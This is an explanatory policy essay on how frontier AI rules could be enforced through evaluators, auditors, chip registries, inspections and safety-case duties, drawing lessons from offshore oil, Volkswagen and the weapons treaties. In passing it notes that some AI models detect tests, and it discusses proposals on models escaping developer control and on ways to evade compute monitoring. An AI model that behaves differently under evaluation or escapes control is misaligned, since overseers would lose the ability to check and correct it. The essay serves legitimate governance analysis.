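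If an evaluator and a company disagree, the evaluator's main recourse is to say so publicly. METR can tell the public that Anthropic removed too much, without revealing what, and Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm a statement. But readers cannot judge such a complaint, because they have not seen the missing material. An evaluator also cannot order a company to delay a release. A law could fill part of this gap by giving the regulator every report in full and the power to act on it. The company could still keep its secrets from competitors.

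### The auditors promised to the White House

Six companies have promised to use outside auditors under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement they signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is now the US administration's name for AI in general.) Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of protection: internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports.

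On 3 December the White House announced that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. An auditor could therefore start work a month before the company has settled the standards to be audited.

The accord also names no government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will meet to develop standards themselves. If an auditor finds a dangerous weakness and the managers disagree, the board committee is supposed to make sure that someone fixes it. The government's new AI task force has no stated role in enforcing the accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*.

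These audits could still be useful, because directors who receive a written warning will find it harder to claim they did not know, and a state attorney general could ask for the report in a lawsuit. The accord may add less at companies that already have evaluators. OpenAI, for example, says its four assessments support its commitments under the accord.

Governments could strengthen private auditing by keeping a register of approved auditors. The authority could exclude firms that own shares in a developer or sell it other services, and strike off auditors that miss obvious problems. Even with a register, or the licensing that California's expert panel has proposed, the state would need enough experts of its own to recognise a bad audit.

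### Capture and the revolving door

Regulatory capture happens when an authority starts to serve the industry it supervises, and it can happen without bribery. Evaluators who need a company's permission for access may soften their criticism to keep it. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that their privileged access "comes at a cost".

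METR and Redwood openly acknowledged this pressure. They stood by their findings on the Hugging Face incident and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. But they said they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. A regulator with a right of entry would not have this worry, because developers could not refuse it access.

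Jobs create another kind of dependence, because few people can judge a frontier model and the companies pay very well. *Trust but Verify*, the guide to implementing California's law, has 13 writers and five advisers. By the time Singer and colleagues published it, one writer had moved to the state office that receives incident reports, another had joined Anthropic, and one adviser, Dean Ball, had joined OpenAI. These moves show how small the field is. They don't suggest that anyone acted improperly, and the state office gained someone who knows the law well.

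Whole organisations can face the same temptation. According to a press report that thezvi relays, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined.

A waiting period before an official can join a developer would reduce the conflict of interest, but it would also make government jobs less attractive to people whom the AI Office already struggles to hire. Rotating inspectors between companies is probably a better first step. It prevents inspectors from becoming too close to one company without restricting where they can work later, and it lets them compare companies and notice when one is doing unusually little.

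The kind of rule also affects regulatory capture. A fixed limit leaves an inspector less room for quiet leniency than a continuing duty does, so companies have more reason to lobby over how the limit is defined. Journalists and rivals can notice that lobbying more easily than an inspector's leniency, but the resulting definition applies to every company.

### Watching chips and data centres

Enforcing a ban on very large training runs would rely on the equipment being too big to hide easily. If a law forbade any run above 10^27 operations, a chip that can perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that speed, would complete about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days. A developer would need about 320,000 such chips to reach the limit in that time. If each chip and its share of the cooling drew 1.5 kilowatts, the run would need about 480 megawatts, roughly what 400,000 American homes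 use. A developer that tried to hide the run by using only 5,000 chips would need almost 16 years to reach the limit.

Inspectors would begin with the supply of chips. A few companies make the most advanced ones, so a government could require them to report each sale and owners to report each resale. A registry of these reports would show where large numbers of chips should be. Inspectors could compare it with electricity use and planning records, then visit the sites and check serial numbers.

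After finding the chips, a regulator must still establish what they are being used for. A data centre of that size might be training a forbidden model or answering questions from millions of customers. To help inspectors tell the difference, the equipment could regularly store a short digital fingerprint of its work in a form the owner cannot alter. An inspector would later choose a few chips, ask the owner for the full records, and repeat a small part of the computation to see whether the fingerprints match.

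The inspector could check a random sample of chips rather than every chip. If a registry lists 2 million chips and a secret run uses 320,000 of them, a random sample of 20 has a 97% chance of including at least one chip from the run. If the run uses only 10,000, the inspector needs a sample of about 600 for a 95% chance. This assumes that the fingerprints are reliable and that the registry is complete, because smuggled chips missing from the registry could not be sampled.

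Newer training methods make the inspection harder. In reinforcement learning, much of the computing goes into running the model to produce attempts, which looks a lot like serving customers. A developer could also spread a training run over several sites, perhaps in different countries, and inspectors would then have to add up the computing done at each one.

The strongest practical objection is that inspection is intrusive. Data centres process medical records, business secrets and military work, and few governments would welcome foreign inspectors. Fingerprints reveal little by themselves, but inspectors who repeat part of a training run need the training data and the model's design. Anthropic generally withholds that design even from METR. Fully verifying a training run would therefore require more access to the design than the most open voluntary arrangement now provides. A government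 could limit the exposure by making inspectors work in a sealed room on the company's premises, with no way to take files out.

The other main objection is that developers keep learning to train with less hardware. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every year, the 320,000-chip run would need only about 10,000 chips after five years. It would then use about 3 × 10^25 operations, far below the legal limit. Legislators could lower the limit every year, but each reduction would extend the law to more data centres, including those of companies and universities with no dangerous plans. Monitoring chips could probably slow the largest projects for some years, but it would become less effective, or much more intrusive, as training became more efficient.

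### Whether bans need less capacity

Supporters of bans often expect that a small regulator can enforce them, and for some bans this is right. One official with a phone could search the app stores for undressing apps, save the advertisements and ask the stores to remove them. A clerk could find out which developers had failed to file a disclosure statement in New York. Neither task requires an AI researcher or a visit to the company.

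To enforce a ban on models that can help design a pathogen, the regulator has to know that the model exists, obtain a version without safeguards and find biologists to test it. It would need the same people and access to check a company's risk assessment under a continuing duty. The ban may even need more public staff, because a duty requires the company to run the first tests and record the results. A ban alone doesn't require anyone to look for breaches, and more than half of the bans that Schwab and colleagues studied do not address who would notice one.

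A regulator needs little capacity to enforce the EU's image ban against undressing apps, but enforcing it against general-purpose image tools takes nearly as much as enforcing a continuing duty.

A ban can still save work once inspectors have the evidence. Suppose testing a model properly takes 60 working days. Officials enforcing a duty might then spend another 60 arguing with the company about whether its safeguards were adequate. A ban with a measured limit would halve the work, because officials would only have to compare the test result with the limit, but the regulator would still need the people and the access for the first 60 days. A legislature that chose a capability ban to save money on inspectors would in practice be relying on developers to report themselves.

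## Evidence from other safety regulation

Outside AI, regulators have often relied on companies to report on themselves, and this has sometimes worked. The best evidence comes from American factories, because economists could compare plants with and without a planning duty.

### Plans to reduce toxic chemicals

During the 1990s, fourteen US states made manufacturing plants plan how to reduce toxic pollution and file public reports on their progress. The laws didn't set a required reduction or a method. A plant could in principle study its options, find them all too expensive and change nothing.

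*Are management-based regulations effective* (Bennear, 2007) tested whether the plans made any difference. The study followed just over 31,000 plants and compared states with and without planning laws. Its data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a national register to which large plants report their releases of certain chemicals each year. It allowed for differences in the plants, in other regulations and in residents' attitudes to the environment. Plants with a planning duty reduced their releases by 30% more than other plants, according to Stavins and Miller in *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, the final report on the project behind the study.

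Other research supports this. Ramirez Harrington, in *Effectiveness of State Pollution Prevention Programs and Policies*, followed plants owned by large companies from 1991 to 2001 and found that those with planning and reporting duties did more to prevent pollution. *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* covers a wider group of state and federal programmes and finds a smaller reduction, of 11% to 15%.

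The main weakness of this evidence is that plants measure their own releases and report them only for chemicals they use above a threshold quantity. Suppose a plant releases 500 pounds each of two chemicals. The next year, it uses slightly less of the first, falls below the threshold and stops reporting it, and releases 495 pounds of the second. Its reported releases fall from 1,000 pounds to 495, but its true releases may have fallen only to 995.

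Stavins and Miller report that this effect could account for up to 40% of the fall in reported releases in Massachusetts. That share can't be applied directly to Bennear's result, because plants in every state faced the federal thresholds. But a planning law gives plants an extra reason to stay just below a threshold, so some of the 30% may come from plants doing so.

A duty to write risk management plans for hazardous chemicals led some small firms to handle them more dangerously. *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), a study by the National Academies, which advise the US government, describes firms that moved chemicals off-site to get below the threshold for the requirement and stored some of them in unsafe conditions.

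The effect of planning also seems to fade. The National Academies cite Bennear's study among research suggesting that the benefits are hard to sustain, because planning becomes a paperwork exercise for at least some firms. Managers deal with the easy problems first, so each new plan achieves less. People in the offshore oil industry use the term "pencil-whipping" for thick documentation that has little to do with what workers do.

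Planning still did more than disclosure alone, at least in chlorine manufacturing. Stavins and Miller found no evidence that having to publish their chemical releases led manufacturers to adopt cleaner technology or close dirtier plants. This is discouraging for laws that mainly require AI developers to publish documents, although one industry is limited evidence.

Coglianese and Crum, who want management duties for AI, cite Bennear's result and a fall in foodborne illness after the United States required food companies to plan for safety. Both examples involve harms that, unlike major industrial accidents, happen often enough to be counted.

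### Offshore safety cases

On 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the British North Sea, restarted a pump that had been out of use for maintenance. Fuel leaked and caught fire, and the explosions killed 167 people. At the time, Britain had detailed rules for offshore equipment and procedures. Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp argue in *What Difference has the Cullen Report made* that these rules encouraged companies to comply with a list instead of studying the dangers of their own platforms.

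A public inquiry under the judge Lord Cullen made 106 recommendations, and in 1992 the government introduced a duty on every operator to write a "safety case", a document showing that the operator had identified the major hazards on its installation and reduced the risks to as low as was "reasonably practicable". The operator could not operate the installation until the regulator had accepted the document, and had to keep it up to date for the life of the installation. The government also moved supervision from the Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator.

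To see whether the new system worked, Acheampong and colleagues studied leaks of oil and gas, which can cause disasters like Piper Alpha but are much more common. Companies recorded 4,294 leaks between 1992 and 2012, of which 192 were major. After allowing for the age, type and location of the installations and the depth of water, the economists found that leaks fell by 3.2% a year from 1995 to 2011. Over 16 years that adds up to about 41%. (The paper also gives a total of 21%, but this seems to mistake a fall of 0.21 leaks for a percentage.)

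The safety case may not have caused the downward trend. The data begin after the new rules took effect, so nobody can compare the trend with the earlier one, and every installation had to comply, so there is no comparison group. When the economists added the oil price to their model, the trend was no longer statistically significant.

The timing also casts some doubt on whether the duty to write a safety case caused the improvement. By the paper's yearly estimates, there were about as many leaks per installation in 2004 as in 1995, and then the number fell by roughly 40% by 2008, so the duty would have taken more than a decade to have this effect. A more likely cause is the campaign that HSE ran from 2004 to 2007, in which inspectors visited nearly 100 installations to check the maintenance of safety-critical equipment.

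British waters have not had another disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha, but this is only weak evidence that the new rules reduced the risk. Before the rules, the industry had one such disaster in about 25 years. If the risk had not changed, the chance of having none in the 34 years since 1992 would be about one in four.

HSE's own review relied mostly on opinion. *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations* (Burger, 2019) reports surveys, workshops and interviews in which most participants agreed that the safety case was the best way to control major hazards. But the participants were operators, workers' safety representatives and inspectors, and the industry had helped to design the system. Even so, some complained that safety cases kept getting longer and harder to use. When the government revised the rules in 2015, operators spent about £43 million updating the safety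 cases for 320 installations, or roughly £134,000 per installation.

Supervision is also expensive. The National Academies report that HSE and its Norwegian counterpart employ relatively large numbers of specialists to oversee fewer than 500 offshore facilities. HSE staff spend days on an installation talking to workers and managers and watching what they do. If something does not match the safety case, they usually discuss a solution with the operator before imposing a penalty, but they can stop the work immediately if someone is in serious danger.

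In the United States, by contrast, about 125 inspectors covered more than 2,000 offshore facilities and made over 20,000 inspections a year, or about 160 per inspector. They managed this because they mostly worked through checklists, and they often visited several facilities in a day. When the offshore regulator added a duty to manage risk in general, it could not hire and train enough auditors, so it made operators hire independent ones and then needed people who could judge those auditors.

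### The general duty to keep workplaces safe

HSE can discuss a company's plan, and refuse to accept it, before an accident happens. The US workplace safety agency, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), enforces a broad duty but usually has no plan to approve. The general duty clause of a 1970 law requires employers to keep workplaces free from "recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA uses the clause when none of its specific standards covers a danger. It finds possible breaches through inspections, complaints and accident reports, and can act before anyone is injured.

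If an employer contests the charge, OSHA has to prove four things:

- a hazard existed in the workplace;
- the employer or its industry recognised the hazard;
- it was likely to cause death or serious physical harm;
- a feasible measure would have removed it or substantially reduced it.

A specific standard makes OSHA's case much simpler. If a standard requires a guard on a saw, OSHA doesn't have to prove that an unguarded saw is dangerous or that guards work, because it settled both questions when it wrote the standard. OSHA still has to show that the standard applied, that the employer broke it, that workers were exposed, and that the employer knew or should have known.

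OSHA has won some difficult cases under the general duty clause. In 2010 a killer whale at SeaWorld in Florida killed its trainer, and no standard covered work with killer whales. A federal appeals court upheld OSHA's case in 2014, partly because SeaWorld's own safety procedures and incident reports showed that it recognised the danger. But in 2019 OSHA lost a case against a roofing company whose temporary worker collapsed from heatstroke on his first day and later died. The commission that reviews such cases found that OSHA had proved neither that the heat was excessive nor that a feasible measure would have made a material difference.

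OSHA's win rate would be a poor measure of how well the clause works. The agency chooses which employers to charge, so it might win nearly every case by charging only the most obvious offenders. Most employers who contest a charge also settle before a judge decides.

The effect on safety is equally hard to measure. According to OSHA, deaths at work fell from about 38 a day in 1970 to 15 a day in 2023. But the clause took effect nationwide at the same time as many specific standards, and fewer people worked in mines and factories over the same decades. Fines are also small. The maximum for a serious breach was $16,550 in 2025, and SeaWorld paid $7,000 for the breach that the court upheld.

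The SeaWorld decision supports Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages developers from looking for dangers. Under a duty worded like OSHA's, a developer that described a danger in its safety framework could not easily deny having recognised it.

### New Zealand's leaky homes

Lawmakers who find duties too vague sometimes require a result instead and let companies choose how to achieve it. New Zealand did this for buildings in the early 1990s, replacing rules that told builders which materials and methods to use. The new code required, for example, that a building resist water from outside to an "adequate" degree. Local councils and private certifiers decided whether a design was good enough.

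Thousands of new homes let in water, which collected inside the walls and rotted the timber frames. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) cites an estimate by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers of NZ$11.3 billion in liabilities, about 6% of New Zealand's annual output. A higher estimate of NZ$33 billion assumed that 110,000 homes would each cost NZ$300,000 to repair or replace.

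The political scientist Peter May studied the failure in 2003. The National Academies summarise him as finding that enforcement failed because the standards were so vague that regulators struggled to make sure buildings met them. They contrast such standards with precise ones, such as a British rule that the lifeboats on an offshore installation must have places for 150% of the people on board. An inspector can check that rule by counting the people and the places.

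The officials who applied the code also learned too slowly from mistakes. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* describes local authorities applying the code separately, with little feedback about failures elsewhere. A wall could pass inspection and take years to rot, and by then the same council might have approved hundreds more like it.

Insurance and lawsuits did not deter careless building as supporters of flexible rules had expected. Insurers cannot set a sensible price for a risk they do not understand, and many of the companies responsible had closed before owners discovered the damage. Owners and councils paid much of the cost.

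Vague wording was only one cause of the leaks. Builders had also adopted fashionable designs with flat roofs and sealed walls that could not drain, and a change in standards had allowed untreated timber, which rots faster. Precise rules would also have produced leaky homes if they had permitted the same timber and walls. According to *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, New Zealand replaced the system in 2004 with a more conservative one that was still performance-based, so the government evidently did not think that regulating results was the mistake.

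May (2007), in *Regulatory regimes and accountability*, found similar weaknesses in the regulation of food, fire safety and nuclear power. When rules set only goals or require only management systems, it can be unclear who is accountable for a failure, and regulators may gradually adopt the industry's view without anyone noticing.

### Volkswagen's emissions tests

The limits on car emissions were precise, unlike the vague New Zealand code. US law set a maximum for nitrogen oxides, gases that damage the lungs, and specified a laboratory test with fixed speeds and times. It also banned "defeat devices", software or equipment that weakens emission controls in normal driving.

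Volkswagen broke both rules for years. From the 2009 model year, its diesel cars in the United States had software that recognised the emissions test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed and other signals. The software ran the emission controls fully during the test but reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit.

Outsiders discovered this almost by accident. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment. The group hoped to show European regulators that diesel cars could be clean under strict American rules. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, although both had passed tests in a California state laboratory. The third car, a BMW, was mostly within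 the limit.

The engineers published their results in May 2014, and Californian and federal officials started asking questions. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update. California tested the updated cars and found they still emitted too much. Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that it had cheated, but only when officials threatened not to approve the next year's models. About 11 million cars worldwide contained the software, and the scandal cost the company more than $30 billion.

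The engineers who caught Volkswagen needed skill but little money or legal power. They spent well under $100,000 and did not need the company's permission, because they could borrow or rent the cars. Forcing the company to confess, however, required a regulator that could keep its new models off the market.

Proving the breach required a precise limit, but the fixed test made the cheating possible. The National Academies suggest that regulators also track measures outside the official standard, to catch companies that perform well only on the official ones. The European Union added road tests for new cars in 2017. Outsiders can test a public AI model in a similar way, although some models also detect tests. Outsiders cannot test a company's internal model.

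### Two weapons bans

Bans on whole classes of weapons allow a rough comparison between a prohibition with inspectors and one without. Nearly every country has joined both the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. Each forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile the weapons it covers.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states must declare their chemical weapons and the factories that make or use certain chemicals. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons check the declarations, visit chemical plants and watch the destruction of weapons. By July 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes.

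Inspection did not stop all cheating. Syria joined in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes, but the organisation's investigators later concluded that Syrian government forces had used chemical weapons several times after that. Britain accused Russia of poisoning a former spy in Salisbury in 2018 with a nerve agent that Russia had never declared. A member can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but none had done so as of 2025.

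The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors and no binding declarations. States are supposed to exchange information every year, but many do not, and nobody checks what they send. Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose commercial and military secrets.

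The Soviet Union helped write the biological weapons treaty and then ran a huge secret weapons programme in breach of it. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western governments could not prove otherwise. They learned the scale of the programme only when a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the breach in 1992.

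The treaties differ in more than inspection, so comparing them does not isolate its effect. A chemical arsenal takes tonnes of material and large plants, whereas a few people can grow a dangerous pathogen in a laboratory that looks like a vaccine factory. Inspectors would therefore have had a harder job under the biological treaty. Many states had also come to believe that chemical weapons had little military value, so they gave up less by complying.

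Compliance is also easier to assess under the chemical treaty than under the biological one. If inspectors find no violations at a declared chemical plant, that is some evidence of compliance. The absence of reported breaches of the biological treaty is weaker evidence, because it may only mean that nobody has looked.

### What varied with success

| Rule | Could anyone measure the harm? | Who could check? | Reason to comply | Result |
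| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State laws on toxic chemicals | Yes, but plants measured it themselves | State officials, and the public through reports | Some reductions were cheap or saved money | Larger reductions, which seem to fade |
| Offshore safety cases | Leaks yes; disasters were too rare | Specialists who could enter and stop work | An explosion destroys the company's own platform | Fewer leaks, for uncertain reasons |
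| General duty clause | Injuries yes, but not the effect of the clause | Inspectors with a right to enter | Small fines | Unknown |
| New Zealand building code | Only after years | Councils and certifiers with vague criteria | Many builders had closed before the damage appeared | Failure |
| US diesel emission limits | Yes, precisely | Anyone with a car and the equipment | Real compliance was expensive | Cheating for years, then a large penalty |
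| Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes, for declared stockpiles | International inspectors | Weapons had lost much of their value | Declared stockpiles destroyed; some cheating |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Rarely | Nobody with a right to enter | Little chance of being caught | A vast secret programme; present compliance unclear |

Neither duties nor prohibitions consistently worked better. Measurement mattered in almost every case, and it had to cover what happened in practice. Volkswagen's test was precise but measured the wrong conditions, and New Zealand's officials had no clear measure at all. The National Academies warn regulators against the "streetlight effect", which is choosing a target because it is easy to measure, even though it has little to do with the danger.

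Inspectors can change behaviour under either kind of rule. Hanna and Oliva (2010), in *The Impact of Inspections on Plant-Level Air Emissions*, found that American plants reduced their air emissions by 15% on average after an inspection, and that industries with cheap ways to cut pollution responded more. But inspectors need a way to check what companies tell them. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* argues that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported pollution, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. A plant that expects a check may cut its pollution or just start to report it honestly.

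Firms comply more readily when safety saves them money or protects their own property. Volkswagen had the opposite incentive, and many of New Zealand's builders no longer existed when the bills arrived. When firms lack that incentive, a rule depends much more on outsiders finding breaches early.

### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

Frontier AI is in some ways easier to supervise than most of these industries. It has only a handful of leading developers, so a regulator could have enough staff to supervise them as closely as Britain supervises offshore operators. Even the thinly staffed EU AI Office has several safety specialists for each leading developer, whereas the US offshore regulator had one inspector for every 16 facilities.

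The largest training runs also need data centres that are difficult to hide, so inspectors would at least know where to go. In this respect, training a frontier model is more like making chemical weapons than growing a pathogen. Once trained, however, the model is more like a pathogen, because a thief can copy it in hours and run it on far less equipment. An inspector at the original data centre would learn nothing about the copy.

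Developers have mixed incentives to comply. A disaster could ruin the company whose model caused it, much as an explosion could ruin an oil operator. But most of the victims would be people outside the company, and a developer that slows down for safety may lose customers to a rival long before any disaster.

Measurement is the weakest point in the comparison with AI. Economists could look for a trend in oil leaks because each leak has a size and companies recorded about 215 a year. AI developers have no agreed way to count near misses and have disclosed few serious ones. If they reported ten serious incidents one year and seven the next, the fall could easily be due to chance. A shared definition of a near miss and a record of how much testing and use produced each one would make it possible to learn something before a catastrophe. The US offshore regulator has set up a confidential system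 for reporting near misses partly for this reason.

Fast change also makes the offshore model harder to copy. The National Academies report that Canada's pipeline regulator can take nearly a year to audit one operator's management systems. A frontier developer may release several models in that time. Pipelines change far more slowly than AI, yet American pipeline officials were still struggling to hire people who could assess risk management programmes almost 20 years after first requiring such programmes.

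Nobody has much experience of the worst harms from AI either. After Piper Alpha, investigators could study the pump, the leak and the decisions that led to the explosion, and regulators knew to watch for leaks. Nobody has investigated an AI catastrophe, so regulators have to guess which small failures are likely to precede one. The break-ins of July 2026 are a plausible example, but there might be no such warning before a model helped to design a pathogen.

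These gaps make a planning duty look attractive, since it does not require the regulator to measure risk directly. Stavins and Miller conclude that such duties are most useful where risk is hard to measure, planning is easy to observe, and better planning reduces the risk. Frontier AI meets the first condition and probably meets the second, since auditors could check a developer's planning. The third is uncertain. A factory that looks for ways to use less solvent will often find one, but a developer can search carefully for a way to control a very capable model and still not find one. In that case, a planning duty would reduce the risk only if it also required the developer to stop.

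## Laws and proposals that combine the two

Lawmakers can include a requirement to stop from the start, or they can begin with a broad duty and add firm limits as they learn what is dangerous. Schuett and colleagues recommended the gradual approach in 2024. Under their plan, the law would first give developers a general duty, such as reducing risks to "an acceptable level". Regulators might require a safety case before each release and station some officials permanently in developers' offices. More specific rules would follow as good practices emerged and governments hired more experts.

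### How much detail to start with

Schuett and colleagues think some requirements should start out more specific than others. For each of nine safety practices that the British government listed in 2023, they consider how well people understand the risk, whether a known step would reduce it, and whether companies' interests match the public's.

The proposal would keep the law on safety frameworks abstract. The law would require developers to have a framework and would specify its purpose and main parts. In 2024, methods for setting capability thresholds were new, and experts disagreed widely about which safeguards a dangerous capability required. A legislature that set the thresholds then might well have chosen the wrong ones.

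They would make the reporting rules fairly specific from the start. Governments already know roughly what information they want, and many companies already publish standard descriptions of their models. Companies also have commercial reasons to reveal as little as possible, so they would respond to a vague duty with vague reports. California and New York have since taken much the same approach, fixing the deadline for an incident report in days or hours but letting each developer choose its own thresholds.

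Regulation sometimes becomes less specific over time. US nuclear regulators began with detailed requirements for power plants. These did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident, and many people thought them too burdensome, so from the 1990s the regulators moved towards broader principles. But Schuett and colleagues point out that nuclear regulators started with more expertise than the industry, because the military had developed the technology. AI regulators start with less expertise than the industry, which makes detailed rules riskier at the beginning.

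### Seven assumptions, two years later

The plan rests on seven assumptions, and Schuett and colleagues accept that more specific rules might be better if any of them is wrong.

- Risks from frontier AI are poorly understood and change quickly. This still holds. In November 2026 the AI Security Institute told Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, but that it was "highly uncertain" about this, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*.
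- Many safety practices are new. This is less true than in 2024, since the leading developers now publish frameworks and the EU has a code on what to put in them. But the code still leaves each developer to set its own limits.
- Developers are best placed to invent better safety methods. They still have the models and much of the talent, though outsiders sometimes find what they miss, as US government testers did with ChatGPT Agent.
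- Developers' incentives differ from the public interest. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, reports in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that all three leading developers have retreated from their own safety commitments or worked around them in the past two years. There is some evidence on the other side. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was delaying the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to make it safer, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.
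- Regulators have limited expertise and information. The EU can now demand information, but American and British testers still depend on companies' consent.
- Regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules. This is plausible but untested, because the EU's AI Office had announced no ruling on any frontier developer's safeguards by mid-October.
- Developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires. They probably can, but other people may bear some of the cost.

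In June 2026, the US government in effect restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. The Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) says that the Commerce Department invoked a rarely used power against Anthropic on 12 June. In the letter, senators complained that such unpredictable decisions encourage customers to adopt open-weight Chinese models. If they are right, even companies rich enough to live with uncertainty may lose customers to developers that the regulator cannot reach.

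The plan depends above all on governments building up their capacity, which they have done unevenly. The EU's AI Office has only about 40 safety specialists. The American centre that tests models gets about $10 million a year, which WSOC-TV puts at roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget. A House draft from June 2026 would authorise $100 million a year for the centre, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, but Congress would still have to provide the money in later budgets. Legal powers would not help much without money, and several British regulators told a parliamentary committee that they lacked resources more than powers, according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*.

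Without that capacity, the gradual plan could stall at its first stage, with broad duties that nobody supervises closely. Lawmakers could reduce this danger by giving the regulator a deadline to set its first specific limits. Some current proposals try to do more at the start.

### Four current designs

| Design | Continuing duty | Prohibition | When the state can stop a model | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
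| UK committee's proposed bill | Prevent harm, support safety claims with evidence, reassess after major changes | Limits based on the risks that ministers reject, and criminal misuse of AI | When the developer cannot adequately control the risk | A new regulator |
| Anthropic's draft US bill | Test models, publish a safety plan, report incidents, undergo outside reviews | No general limit, only a court order against a particular model | Foreseeable, near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 people killed or seriously injured | A federal judge in Washington, if the Commerce Department asks |
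| Schatz–Warner bill | Meet the safety standards that a board sets | No public release before the government has received the model | Depends on the board's standards | An AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department |
| ARI blueprint | Keep a framework that meets federal standards, and undergo examinations | No going ahead once a stop condition in the framework applies | When a stop condition applies, or in an emergency | The regulator, or senior officials and then a court in an emergency |

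The British design comes from *Guardrails for Growth*, a report published in November 2026 by the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade and summarised by SCL, a British association for technology lawyers. Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but the committee found that each company uses its own safety threshold and judges for itself whether its models meet it. The report lists ten weaknesses in British safeguards, including missing definitions of unacceptable harm and poor protection for whistleblowers.

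The committee would split the work among three bodies. Ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, the AI Security Institute would supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the limits. This separation would let the institute's testers keep working closely with developers without having to punish them. The regulator could pause dangerous training and testing as well as forbid a release, so it could act on a model even if the company never released it.

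The MPs have no product to protect, but their committee hopes that Britain will export AI assurance (testing and auditing services), and firms that sell these services would gain from a law that made them compulsory. The government has not adopted the proposals. On 30 November Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI and four aims for an international agreement, including incident reporting and independent checks. LBC's list of the aims does not include a power to stop a model.

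Anthropic has shared its draft bill privately with members of Congress. According to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each large developer and its models. An evaluator who found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have 72 hours to report it. The government could block a model only if the feared harm would come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model.

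Anthropic would be one of the companies covered, so it has an interest in the terms. Under its draft, the Commerce Department could not have stopped a model in June without first persuading a judge. The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. But it would require Anthropic to undergo outside review, which no federal law now does. In a November essay, Amodei also called for measures to manage the pace of frontier development, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Baker Botts describes no such measure in the draft.

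Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on 24 September and tried to force a vote on it soon afterwards. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* links the bill to voters' growing anxiety about AI, so the sponsors had electoral as well as safety reasons to act. Schatz argues that companies should not regulate themselves, according to Grube (2026) in *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*, which also describes a duty to share new models with the government before release. Mills describes enforceable standards and daily fines. Neither mentions a separate power to block a model, so the bill's effect would depend heavily on the standards the board wrote.

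An earlier Warner bill suggests how pre-release access might work. It would require developers to give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). The bill covers any model that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or that someone could modify to do so (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). This definition is tied more closely to the danger than a computing threshold is, but, as under one version of California's SB 1047, a developer would have to assess its model's abilities to find out whether the law applied.

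ARI's blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, goes into the most detail. It covers developers that have begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each developer would write a framework covering five risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats;
- cyberattacks;
- automated AI research;
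- harmful manipulation;
- loss of control and other dangers from autonomous models.

For each risk, the framework would have to specify which test results require a response and when the developer must notify the government. It would also have to set conditions for stopping development or deployment, and it would cover models that the developer uses only internally.

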